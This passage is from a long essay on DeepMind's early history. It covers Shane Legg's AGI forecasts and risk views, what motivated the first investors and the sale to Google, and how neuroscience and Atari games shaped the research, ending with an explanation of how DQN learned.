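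Two months before that post, he had given the Halloween talk that Wood described. In the scenario on its last slide, he assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would be able to do 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second, and that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (an early form of deep learning) and understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and the promising ones would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. The nightmare, which the thesis had left vague, was that nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning a way to guarantee that a superintelligent machine would be safe for people.

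On 31 December 2011, Legg posted that he was leaving his prediction unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal distribution has a long right tail, so its mean is later than its mode, or peak. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, these figures imply even odds by about 2027 and a 90% chance by about 2036. In the LessWrong interview the same year, Legg gave 2028 for even odds and 2050 for 90%. His two dates for even odds were close, but he seems to have been much less sure about the 90% date.

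In the same post he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned, and to solve simple problems, including new ones. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that handled text, images, video games and actions, came fairly close to this description in 2022, about three years after his deadline.

Legg has kept the date but now defines the target more carefully. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reported that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In 2011 he had forecast "human-level" machine intelligence while calling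 "human level" a rather vague term. The forecast has not changed if he meant what he now calls minimal AGI, but it has slipped by several years if he meant something closer to full AGI.

He repeated the even odds in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with the Financial Times. He disagreed with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had both said that AGI had arrived. By keeping the odds at 50%, he in effect raised his forecast. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018. Once 2018 had passed without it, the same forecast implied only about a 44% chance by 2028, and the figure should have kept falling. He must have found the progress since then faster than he had expected.

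### What Legg told LessWrong in 2011

The interview was one of a series in which a LessWrong member emailed experts about risks from AI. The introduction described Legg's work on AIXI, his thesis and his prize, but not DeepMind, which was about a year old. These were the questions, slightly shortened, and his answers:

| Question | Legg's answer |
|---|---|
| If no catastrophe halts progress, by what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence? | 2018, 2028 and 2050. |
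| How likely is badly done AI to cause human extinction, or human suffering? | For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"; nobody has a good estimate. Prolonged suffering is quite unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently. |
| How likely is a human-level AI to modify itself into a vastly superhuman one within hours, days or five years? | No figure. The people who understood the system would probably scale it up first. Self-improvement after that could be very fast or impossible. |
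| Is it important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before solving AGI? | It is a chicken and egg problem. Some theory is useful now, but without a concrete understanding of AGI, abstract analysis will be very shaky. |
| How much money does reducing the risk require? | Much more than at present, though the biggest obstacle is cultural. |
| Does AI outweigh other existential risks? | It is his "number 1 risk for this century". An engineered pathogen is a close second, though he knows little about those. |
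| How does awareness of the risk compare with the ideal? | It is too low, but if companies or governments start to panic secretly, the result could be an arms race. |
| What milestone would put human-level AI within five years? | A machine that learns a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfers what it learns between them would be getting close. |

Journalists later made much of the extinction figure, but it is easy to misread. Legg was estimating the risk of extinction given that people had already done AI badly. The overall risk would be that estimate multiplied by the chance of doing AI badly, which nobody asked him for. If that chance were one in two, his range of 5% to 50% would become 2.5% to 25%. This is still an extraordinary risk for the co-founder of an AGI company to accept as possible, and the width of the range suggests that he was being honest about his uncertainty.

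The chicken and egg answer is probably more important for understanding DeepMind. In it, Legg offers a reason to pursue AGI research even though the risks look like a reason not to build AGI. If nobody can make AGI safe without understanding how it will work, then research towards AGI is also a step towards safety. The weak point is that researchers could in principle study a class of systems and check that it was safe before building one. Legg would presumably have answered that nobody in 2011 knew which class to study.

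Legg's answers on money and awareness also suggest why someone who feared AGI might not have said so loudly. He thought the serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could come in their lifetimes. Persuading the public that AGI was possible would therefore have helped that study, even without any mention of danger. And if he feared that alarm could start an arms race, he had some reason to be careful about where he raised it. But this is speculation about his motives, and a problem with it is that someone could count even DeepMind's silence about risk as evidence of Legg's influence.

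### One parent and several teams

Legg had also thought about what kind of organisation should build AGI. In a 2009 blog post, he wrote that the Singularity Institute, as he understood it, thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aimed at a provably correct design, had any hope of being safe. He thought that betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", would almost certainly fail.

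He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress and pick up new ones. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the focus would switch to making that team's design as safe as possible.

The plan depends on noticing when to switch. Legg's own forecasts suggest this might be hard, since he thought self-improvement could be very fast once people had scaled a system up. The plan also depends on the parent owning the leading team. If an outside rival were ahead, pausing to work on safety would only let it extend its lead.

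DeepMind did not become a venture capital firm, but the post shows that at least one founder had a plan for AGI in which safety was part of the reason for the organisation's structure. It also shows that Legg shared the Singularity Institute's worry but rejected its strategy, so he was not merely its delegate.

### Near and dangerous are different beliefs

People who say that DeepMind's story came from Legg can mean that the company got from him its belief that AGI is definable and near, or its belief that AGI is dangerous.

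Legg traces the date in his forecast to Kurzweil, and his definition of intelligence came from his work with Hutter. His worry about risk is harder to trace to a single book or moment. He told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind, and that he had known Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, since about 2005 and had talked with him about it on and off. Legg's thesis also cites several people who had warned about advanced AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees.

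People can talk about AGI and want to build it without sharing the Singularity Institute's view of its danger. Goertzel, who had helped to spread the term, rejected that view in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), while he was one of the institute's advisers and was working on an AI project of his own.

The Legg–Hutter measure makes it possible to state the danger of superintelligence clearly, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. It rates an agent by how much reward it gets, whatever the reward is for, so a machine could be superintelligent by this standard and have goals that are good, bad or pointless for people. Predicting catastrophe requires a further premise, such as that people will probably fail to give the machine the right goals. In his thesis, Legg wrote more neutrally that "power amplifies intention".

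Legg's case for preparing early depends on both his forecast of AGI in 2028 and his belief that it would be dangerous. There would be little reason to prepare early for a danger a thousand years away, or for AGI that posed no danger. Legg held both beliefs before he met Hassabis.

### Goal, date and warning

A defender of the Legg view can therefore say that Legg supplied the goal, a forecast of when it would be reached, and a warning about the risk. Hassabis wanted a general learning machine, and Legg had a mathematical account of what "general" meant. Legg's forecast also gave the company an estimate it needed, of whether the AI that Hassabis thought would help science was ten years away or a hundred. Before the company existed, Legg had already said in print that success could end in disaster.

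The claim about the date is the best supported of these, because Legg's forecast was on his blog in 2009 and Hassabis credits the blog when discussing DeepMind's own estimate. The date may also have mattered most in practice. Legg remarked in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of being labelled cranks, so a founder willing to publicly name a year was rare.

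The claim that DeepMind's goal came from Legg is weaker. Hassabis was already aiming at AGI by 2005, and the definition that DeepMind now gives is much closer to his than to Legg's formula, a sum over computable environments. Legg gave the company a way to think about progress, but it would probably have pursued much the same goal without the formula.

Legg clearly gave the warning, but most of the early evidence comes from a thesis, a talk to 50 people and a website for enthusiasts, which were public only in a limited sense. By September 2026 the setting was more public. Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and the DeepMind Institute, which he leads with Hassabis and Manyika, opened with an essay by all three, with Legg's name first, about the urgent need to understand what AGI will mean for humanity.

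## What persuaded the first investors, 2010 to 2014

Hassabis and Legg met at UCL in 2009, and by 2010 both worked at its Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. Hassabis wanted to build AGI, and Legg wanted people to start thinking about its safety well before it arrived. Neither aim had an obvious source of funding, because a company would have nothing to sell for years.

So DeepMind's existence depended on whoever was willing to pay for AGI in 2010, and it matters whether those people were worried about superintelligence.

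Mallaby gives Legg's ideas an even larger role. He told the podcaster Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that a lecture Legg gave in 2009 "caused the foundation of DeepMind". Mallaby describes a grainy video of the lecture in which Legg explains that algorithms, data and computers are all improving, and predicts superintelligence by 2030. Legg then says, with an excited smile, that it may do things people can't control. When someone in the audience objects that he has described a threat to humanity but no antidote, Legg giggles and repeats the question of how to stop it. Mallaby thinks he laughed because annihilation is absurd to contemplate.

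Hassabis had already been aiming at AGI for years, so the lecture probably didn't cause him to pursue it. But the lecture, or simply knowing Legg, could have encouraged him, because Legg had a definition of the goal and a date for it. Hassabis could have valued the definition and the date without sharing Legg's worry.

### Two talks at the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 both men spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, to an audience about as receptive to AGI as any in the world. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a post on LessWrong, lists Hassabis's talk as "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI" and Legg's as "Universal measures of intelligence". A profile of Hassabis on the site of SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him stalling on stage just before the word "AGI", as though he had only then realised he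 was stating his ambition out loud.

Hassabis's approach lay between copying the brain and ignoring it. He told The Kurzweil Library that he was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in the neurons, synapses and chemicals that carry them out. He thought that ignoring the brain altogether would be "crazy", but that building AGI by simulating its wiring was at least 50 years away. His example was HMAX, a brain-inspired image-recognition program that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT.

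Legg's talk was about how to tell whether a machine is getting more intelligent. Nobody can calculate his and Hutter's formula exactly, so he had devised a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, that automatically ran a program through more than 1,000 environments. He tried it on Monte-Carlo AIXI, a cut-down version of Hutter's ideal agent that samples possible futures at random because it cannot work through them all. Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post written days later, called this the most interesting talk of the Summit. The blogger complained that Legg did not specify the set of possible environments. Legg said doing so would take a 50-page paper. He also said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

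The talks complemented each other, since Hassabis had a route to AGI and Legg had a way to measure progress along it. But the two men's interests overlapped more than their talks' titles suggest. Five months earlier, at a seminar in Oxford, Legg had argued in *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010) that neuroscience offered useful design insights for AGI. Hassabis said something similar in San Francisco.

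Judging by the titles of the two men's talks, a potential investor in the audience would have heard how to build AGI and how to measure it. Neither man seems to have chosen danger as his subject, although the Singularity Institute ran the event.

### Peter Thiel's bet

The founders had gone to America to look for money. According to Millicosm's *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Thiel already had ties to Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* describes Thiel as at least partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career.

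Mallaby told the story at the Council on Foreign Relations. Hassabis remarked to Thiel, who had been a strong chess player, that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, two pieces of roughly equal value that move in completely different ways. He did not mention his company. Thiel was interested enough to invite him to his house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

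In December 2010 Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind, according to Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, a newsletter article that retells parts of Mallaby's book. That valued the company at roughly $5 million. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis recalls that DeepMind had only a couple of million dollars in funding while it struggled with Pong, and that the founders took no salary.

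Accounts of why Founders Fund invested focus on one partner's support and Thiel's taste for improbable bets, with little about science or the risks of AI. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of the Ferriss interview, gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm who championed DeepMind when most people thought AI was a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make improbable bets, on the theory that the biggest returns come from companies other investors have dismissed. DeepMind's location made it an even more improbable bet. According to a *Book review* in the newsletter AI Book Review, Thiel said that investing in AI in the UK was like investing in Cambodia.

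Thiel's later behaviour is better evidence of why he invested than the reasons he gave. LessWrong's *Book review* reports that by late 2012 he had given up on further investment in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream in 2012" bizarre, but it fits someone who was buying neglected ideas cheaply much better than someone who was investing because AGI might be dangerous. A large stake in the leading company would have become more useful to the second kind of investor as AGI came closer.

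Thiel has since turned against the people who introduced him to DeepMind. In a talk that Gizmodo reported, he said that the modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence of what he thought in 2010, when Yudkowsky was less well known for wanting to stop scientific work.

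### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". One of his examples was that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window", meaning far outside the range of ideas that respectable people would discuss.

Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduces Altman's post and interprets it as a retort. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and other AI leaders for humanity's coming doom, and Altman was giving him credit for something he seemed to want nothing to do with. Readers on Reddit disagreed about what Altman meant. A retort can still be accurate, but Altman had no part in DeepMind's founding, so his post adds little to Mallaby's account of it.

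None of these accounts denies Yudkowsky's introduction, but they disagree about how much it mattered. Hassabis could well have met Thiel that weekend without Yudkowsky's help. He spoke at a conference Thiel attended, Legg already knew people at the Singularity Institute, and Hassabis was evidently good at starting conversations about chess. It is harder to see where they would have met without the Summit, which existed because of the institute Yudkowsky had helped found. In DeepMind's case, Altman's point is therefore stronger as a claim about Yudkowsky's circle than about Yudkowsky himself.

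Whether Yudkowsky's introduction accelerated AGI also depends on what would have happened without it. If DeepMind would have raised the same money from somebody else a month later, he accelerated nothing. If DeepMind would not have existed until 2013, he may have brought AGI forward, which is the opposite of what he has since argued for.

### The British investors, and a family in favour

British investors were the obvious people to ask for funding, both before and after the Summit. Hassabis said at Stanford that there were not many of them. They were the venture capitalists whom the two-step plan confused, and according to The Wire's review of Mallaby's book, they laughed it off.

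Hassabis had met this kind of reaction in the 1990s, when he was raising money for his games company. Mallaby said at the book launch that a London financier gave Hassabis far too much to drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader, reasoning that chess players are bright.

Investors had fairly good reason to be confused by the DeepMind pitch. A venture capital fund usually has to return money to its own investors within about ten years, and Mallaby thinks the first AI product was clearly more than a decade away. One prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense", so even an investor who had taken expert advice might have declined. "Solve everything else" would not have helped, because it didn't identify a paying customer. The science framing may have been exactly what Hassabis believed, but it was of little use in raising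 money from people who wanted a product.

One British investor, the financier David Gammon, did say yes. He told Hassabis and Suleyman that final approval depended on his family, so they had to pitch at his house to his wife, an artist, and his three sons. Gammon warned Hassabis that he would not get the vote of the youngest, Cameron, who was still in middle school, unless he could explain the idea to him. The family voted unanimously to invest.

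Hassabis later told Mallaby that he couldn't have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon, though he did not enjoy the experience. "I mean, I'm a serious scientist," he said.

Of the early backers, Gammon seems to have had the motive closest to Hassabis's own. He was driven neither by fear nor by profit in the ordinary sense. He told Mallaby that AGI had a deeply religious aspect and was really about "finding God's algorithm". Hassabis has said something similar. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis had said to him, in a North London park, that understanding nature would bring him closer to "what I would call God".

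### Jaan Tallinn's worry

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, is the investor whose concern about risk is best documented. He was not in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third, series B and C, and ended up with about 1% of the company. People sometimes describe him and Thiel as DeepMind's first funders, which Tallinn called "moderately misleading" in a forum exchange headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

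Tallinn's reasons are clear from a May 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is a paraphrased transcript that both men edited. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared his position to having a terminal disease. He thought the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and knew of between two and five. He also said he cared more about the final results than about commercial by-products.

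Tallinn was talking about research groups in general, so it is only an inference, though a fairly safe one, that he backed DeepMind for this reason. The same reason also explains why he would fund the development of AGI when he was so afraid of it. He believed that Google was already working on AGI, and DeepMind's founders had at least thought about safety.

Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, replied that they understood the situation so poorly that the steps they thought would defuse the bomb might be the ones most likely to set it off. He was talking about the Singularity Institute's research, but his doubt applies more clearly to funding an AGI company in order to make AGI safer, as this investment did, and Amodei later ran an AGI company.

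### Elon Musk's rockets

Musk's motives for investing are harder to separate. *The control key* (2023) recounts that he met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and that they "hit it off right away". Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory, where Musk said over a canteen table that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation destroyed the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines could become superintelligent and surpass people.

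In the version Mallaby told at the book launch, Hassabis said that if his AI wanted to follow Musk to Mars, it would simply build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

Musk became one of DeepMind's investors. *Leadership & Staff*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists him among its owners with Thiel, Tallinn, the entrepreneur Scott Banister and the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures. In early 2014 Musk tried to buy the whole company. In a passage quoted by the LessWrong reviewer, Mallaby writes that he did so "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity" and was still bitter a year later that he had failed. At the book's launch, Mallaby put more weight on Musk's will to win and his wish to be the dominant industrialist of the century.

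These motives are compatible. Someone who thinks AI may be the most powerful technology ever made, and who trusts nobody else with it, has both a safety reason and a selfish reason to want to own it. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell which reason is motivating that person, and perhaps the person will too.

The canteen story is more informative about Hassabis, because in it he himself presents AI as a risk. He does so in private, two years before the sale to Google, to Musk, a billionaire who was already thinking about extinction. This gives some support to the single-project view. But Hassabis was telling the story about a decade later, when a warning to Musk about AI had come to look prescient.

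### The sale to Google

By 2013 DeepMind was teaching programs to play Atari games, which was both good science and good marketing, because many potential investors had grown up with the games. On the strength of this work, Hassabis set out to raise $65 million in the series C round. When the round was nearly complete, Founders Fund went back on a promise of $10 million. According to Blockworks, Hassabis found a replacement only at the last minute, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll.

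An email had recently arrived from Alan Eustace, an executive at Google. Larry Page, Google's chief executive, wanted to assemble several AI teams and had sent Eustace Hassabis's name that morning. Page had a family reason to be interested, since his father had worked on early AI as an academic. Musk may also have helped by boasting to Page about his investment in DeepMind. If so, the boast worked against him, because he soon wanted to buy the company himself.

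Page argued that Hassabis could spend his career trying to build something like Google, or join Google and use its resources to build AGI. Hassabis thought this was "a pretty good argument". He told Mallaby that he was fed up with justifying what he knew was "the biggest thing of all time", and that endless "inane conversations" with investors had made him feel his brain was atrophying. He expected to get a great many computers at Google and then solve intelligence.

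Hassabis gave Fortune a grander explanation in 2026. He said he cared about the mission, not the money. He knew that DeepMind was in some ways underselling itself, but he said Google's computing power would bring AGI, and the answers to his scientific questions, closer. He also told Page that this might be the most important acquisition Google had ever made. Both explanations are believable, since a scientist who wants to get on with his work has good reason to be tired of fundraising. But only the tiredness and the near-missed payroll help to explain why he sold when he did.

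Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house, partly to keep pressure on Google, and Zuckerberg told him that AI was amazing and would be central to Facebook. When Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not understand how much more important AI was, though Zuckerberg may just have been polite. Turning down the higher bid is good evidence that Hassabis was not simply after the money. He also turned down Musk, because Musk did not have enough computers.

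Published prices for the sale vary. Mallaby gives £400 million, or $658 million, Blockworks has $650 million, and Fortune's interviewer said about $500 million. Pulse.ng's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* took the number of shares from the UK company register, and from those it is possible to work out roughly what each holder received at a price of $650 million:

| Holder | Shares | Stake | Value at $650 million |
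|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Everyone else | 6,876,188 | 41.9% | $272 million |

Blockworks also says Hassabis made $136 million, which is consistent with its price and the register, but this doesn't support the price if somebody calculated one figure from the other. At that price, Tallinn's 1% would have been worth about $6.5 million.

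Founders Fund was the largest holder shown, ahead of any of the founders. It did extremely well from the investment, although it had lost interest in late 2012. Profit is enough to explain why it invested, whatever its partners thought about superintelligence.

Page's motives had even less to do with AI risk. According to the LessWrong reviewer, he thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, a view Musk strongly disliked. DeepMind did obtain conditions, including some independence, a London headquarters and an ethics board. But Page, who drove the purchase and whose company would pay for the research from then on, seems to have thought Legg's central worry was a kind of prejudice.

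### Would the money have come anyway?

Fear of AI was mostly not why the first investors funded DeepMind. Tallinn is the only early investor who clearly seems to have been moved by risk, and he arrived after the first round and ended up with a stake of about 1%. Founders Fund wanted a neglected bet, Gammon wanted God's algorithm, and Musk had several motives.

Worried people may still have been essential in another way, by bringing the founders and investors together. In 2010 the people who took AGI seriously were largely the same people who worried about it, because anyone who expects superintelligence soon is likely to wonder what it will do. The Singularity Institute gathered them at its Summit. An investor there did not have to share the worry as long as he thought AGI was possible, which was a normal opinion in that crowd.

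Mallaby believes that in 2010 "there was no other capital available" and that Hassabis had no plan B. Much of this must come from Hassabis, and founders tend to remember being turned down by everyone else. But the terms of the deal support it. Hassabis was by all accounts unusually persuasive, yet he gave up nearly half of his company for $2.3 million, which he is unlikely to have done if he had a better offer. Gammon's money shows that funding did exist outside the Summit, though one unusual family is a weak funding base for an AGI company.

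DeepMind depended on the Summit crowd for perhaps two or three years, judging by when other investors became interested. Thiel thought AI was mainstream by late 2012. Within about a year, somebody else was willing to fill the gap he had left in series C, and by January 2014 Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy the company.

This estimate is flawed because DeepMind helped to create the demand. Investors in 2013 saw a program that could play Atari games, and Thiel's money had paid for much of the work behind it. Musk may have contributed to Google's interest, and Hassabis knew him partly because Thiel had funded them both. Without the first $2.3 million there might have been no result to show and no bidding war, so we can't assume that a founder with only a business plan would have received the same offers. The LessWrong reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough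 money as independent companies, but they did so after DeepMind had shown that an AGI company could produce results and that somebody would pay hundreds of millions of dollars for one.

Google is the best reason to think the delay would have been short. Tallinn said in 2011 that Google was working on AGI, and by 2013 Page was assembling AI teams whether or not DeepMind joined them. Hassabis says he would have worked on AI in academia if necessary, and Page could have hired him from there. He might then have done much of the same research, but as the head of a team inside a search company, he might have had less freedom to say publicly that the aim was to solve intelligence.

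Without the circle around the Singularity Institute, DeepMind probably could not have started in 2010, though it probably could have started by about 2013 or 2014. If it had been founded in 2013, it would have had to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers from its first day. Instead, it had already spent three years hiring people who had few other places to work on AGI.

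## How far neuroscience and games shaped the research

DeepMind's researchers spent much of the company's first few years teaching programs to play video games, and its leaders often described the work in terms of the brain. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says that he studied neuroscience partly for "inspiration for algorithmic ideas". If the research did work that way, DeepMind took its methods as well as its purpose from science, which would make its description of the work as science much more convincing. But the company might also have described ordinary engineering as brain science because its founder, a neuroscientist, liked to talk that way.

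### Memory and imagination

Hassabis's best-known work in neuroscience dates from his time at UCL. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues asked whether people who have lost their memories can still imagine things. They tested five men with amnesia, all of whom had damage on both sides of the brain to the hippocampus, which people need to remember personal experiences. They compared these patients with ten healthy men, two for each patient, matched for age, education and IQ.

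Each man heard ten short cues. Seven described everyday settings, such as a beach or a museum, and three were about possible events in his own future, such as one next weekend. He had to imagine the scene and describe it in as much detail as he could, without recounting a real memory. The researchers combined the amount of detail, each man's own ratings and a scorer's judgement into a richness score from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the controls 45.1.

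The patients' scenes were also fragmented. After imagining each scene, the men chose statements from a list to describe it, such as "I could see the whole scene in my mind's eye" or "it was a collection of separate images". The patients averaged 0.1 on an index of spatial coherence based on these choices, and the controls averaged 3.7. The researchers then gave one patient photographs, a sound and a smell to go with each scene, and he did no better. He apparently had enough details but could not combine them.

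The paper's title is a little too strong. All five patients could describe something relevant, and one of them, P01, did as well as his controls. P01 may have had enough working hippocampus left. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) reported in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* that he had lost half the volume of both hippocampi but that the remaining tissue was still active in brain scans. Excluding him from the 2007 analysis did not affect the significance of the results. The main scorer also knew which men were patients, although a second scorer who didn't know gave similar marks to a sample of the descriptions.

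The study suggested an idea for designing AI systems. If the brain uses the same machinery to rebuild the past and imagine the future, a program might store its experiences and recombine parts of them to try out plans before acting. This idea is far from an algorithm, because it leaves open what the program should store and how it should recombine the parts into something realistic enough to plan with.

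### What the brain was meant to contribute

Ten years later, Hassabis made the general case with Kumaran and two other colleagues from DeepMind in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review for the journal *Neuron*. They argue that building an intelligent machine is difficult because there are a vast number of possible designs and probably very few of them work. The brain is the only proof so far that any design does, so it makes sense to study it closely.

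DeepMind's researchers expect studying the brain to help in two ways. It can suggest new algorithms, and it can help engineers evaluate the ones they already have. If a method performs disappointingly on a computer but neuroscientists find that the brain relies on it, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

Their best example of using neuroscience to check an AI method is temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions, without waiting for the final reward. Its inventors drew on experiments in animal conditioning. Neuroscientists later found that certain dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like the prediction errors the algorithm calculates. Although this finding gave DeepMind's engineers nothing new to program, it could have helped the company choose reinforcement learning in 2010, when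 the method was unfashionable. Hassabis recalled at Stanford that researchers then mostly used it on toy problems and nobody knew whether it would scale up.

Some of the review's claims are hard to test, because Hassabis and colleagues use "neuroscience" in "the widest possible sense", which includes psychology and the study of behaviour. They also count ideas that AI researchers borrowed without acknowledgement. On those terms, it would be difficult to find an AI method that owed nothing to neuroscience.

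The more specific examples are better. A neural network that learns a second task tends to overwrite what it knew about the first. Brain imaging suggests that animals avoid this partly by making some strengthened connections less changeable. When experimenters reversed these changes, the animals forgot the task. DeepMind's "elastic weight consolidation" similarly identifies the weights that mattered most for the first task and keeps them near their old values while the network learns the second.

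In "episodic control", a program stores the best result it has had from each situation and, in a new situation, picks the action that did best in the most similar ones. Theoretical neuroscientists had argued that such a memory should help most when an animal has little experience. When DeepMind tried it in Atari games, the programs did gain most early in training. This is probably the best evidence in the review that DeepMind used neuroscience as a working method, since the theory led to a prediction about the programs that could have been wrong.

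Both of these algorithms came after DQN, the Atari program that made DeepMind's name, so the early research needs a separate test.

### Why DeepMind started with games

Hassabis gave several reasons at Stanford for starting with games. They are self-contained, a program can practise as often as needed without doing any harm, and a score gives it a clear objective. Games are also a fairer test because other people designed them to be challenging, while researchers who build their own test can easily build one that suits their program.

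Another advantage of Atari games was that other researchers had already turned them into a public test platform, the Arcade Learning Environment, and published scores on it that DeepMind could try to beat.

Games suited Legg's ideas at least as well as Hassabis's. The Legg–Hutter measure rewards decent performance across many environments, and a few dozen Atari games are a crude sample of those. DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN cites the measure and lists both founders among the ten people who conceived the problem and the technical framework. The choice of games is therefore weak evidence of which founder's thinking was behind the research.

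### How DQN learned

The first version of DQN came out in December 2013. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on seven games. It worked like this:

1. The program shrinks the screen to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels. It stacks the last four screens together, since a single still picture does not show which way a ball is moving.
2. A neural network takes in these 28,224 numbers and puts out one number for each action available in the game, of which there are between 4 and 18. Each output is an action value, an estimate of the total future reward if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards.
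3. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes it picks one at random in order to discover things. At the start of training every move is random. After a million frames, one in ten is.
4. It stores what happened: the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. The memory holds the most recent million frames.
5. It draws 32 of these stored experiences at random and adjusts the network so that its estimates fit them better. This step is called experience replay.

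To make the adjustment in the last step, the program works out a target for each experience:

*y* = *r* + γ max<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward the program received, *s*′ is the situation that followed, and the last term is the network's estimate for the best action *a*′ in that situation. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce (*y* − *Q*(*s*, *a*))², the squared difference between the target and the network's original estimate.

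Suppose that in Pong the network gives "move up" a value of 0.5. The program moves up, nobody scores, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the program raises its estimate from 0.5 towards 0.72. Over many steps, the value of winning a point spreads backwards to the moves that led to it.

The network supplies part of its own target, so its errors can feed back into its training. Earlier researchers had shown that combinations of this kind could become unstable, and most of the field had gone back to simpler methods. Mnih and colleagues had no mathematical guarantee that DQN would be stable, but it was stable in all their experiments, partly because of replay. Consecutive frames of a game look alike, so a program that learned from them in order might spend a long time learning only about, say, the left side of the screen.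 Replay mixes them up by drawing old experiences at random.

These were the average scores. The human was an expert player with about two hours' practice at each game:

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
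| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the human at three games and lost badly at the ones that need long-term strategy. It also needed much more practice than the human, as its ten million training frames amount to at least 46 hours of play at the console's speed.

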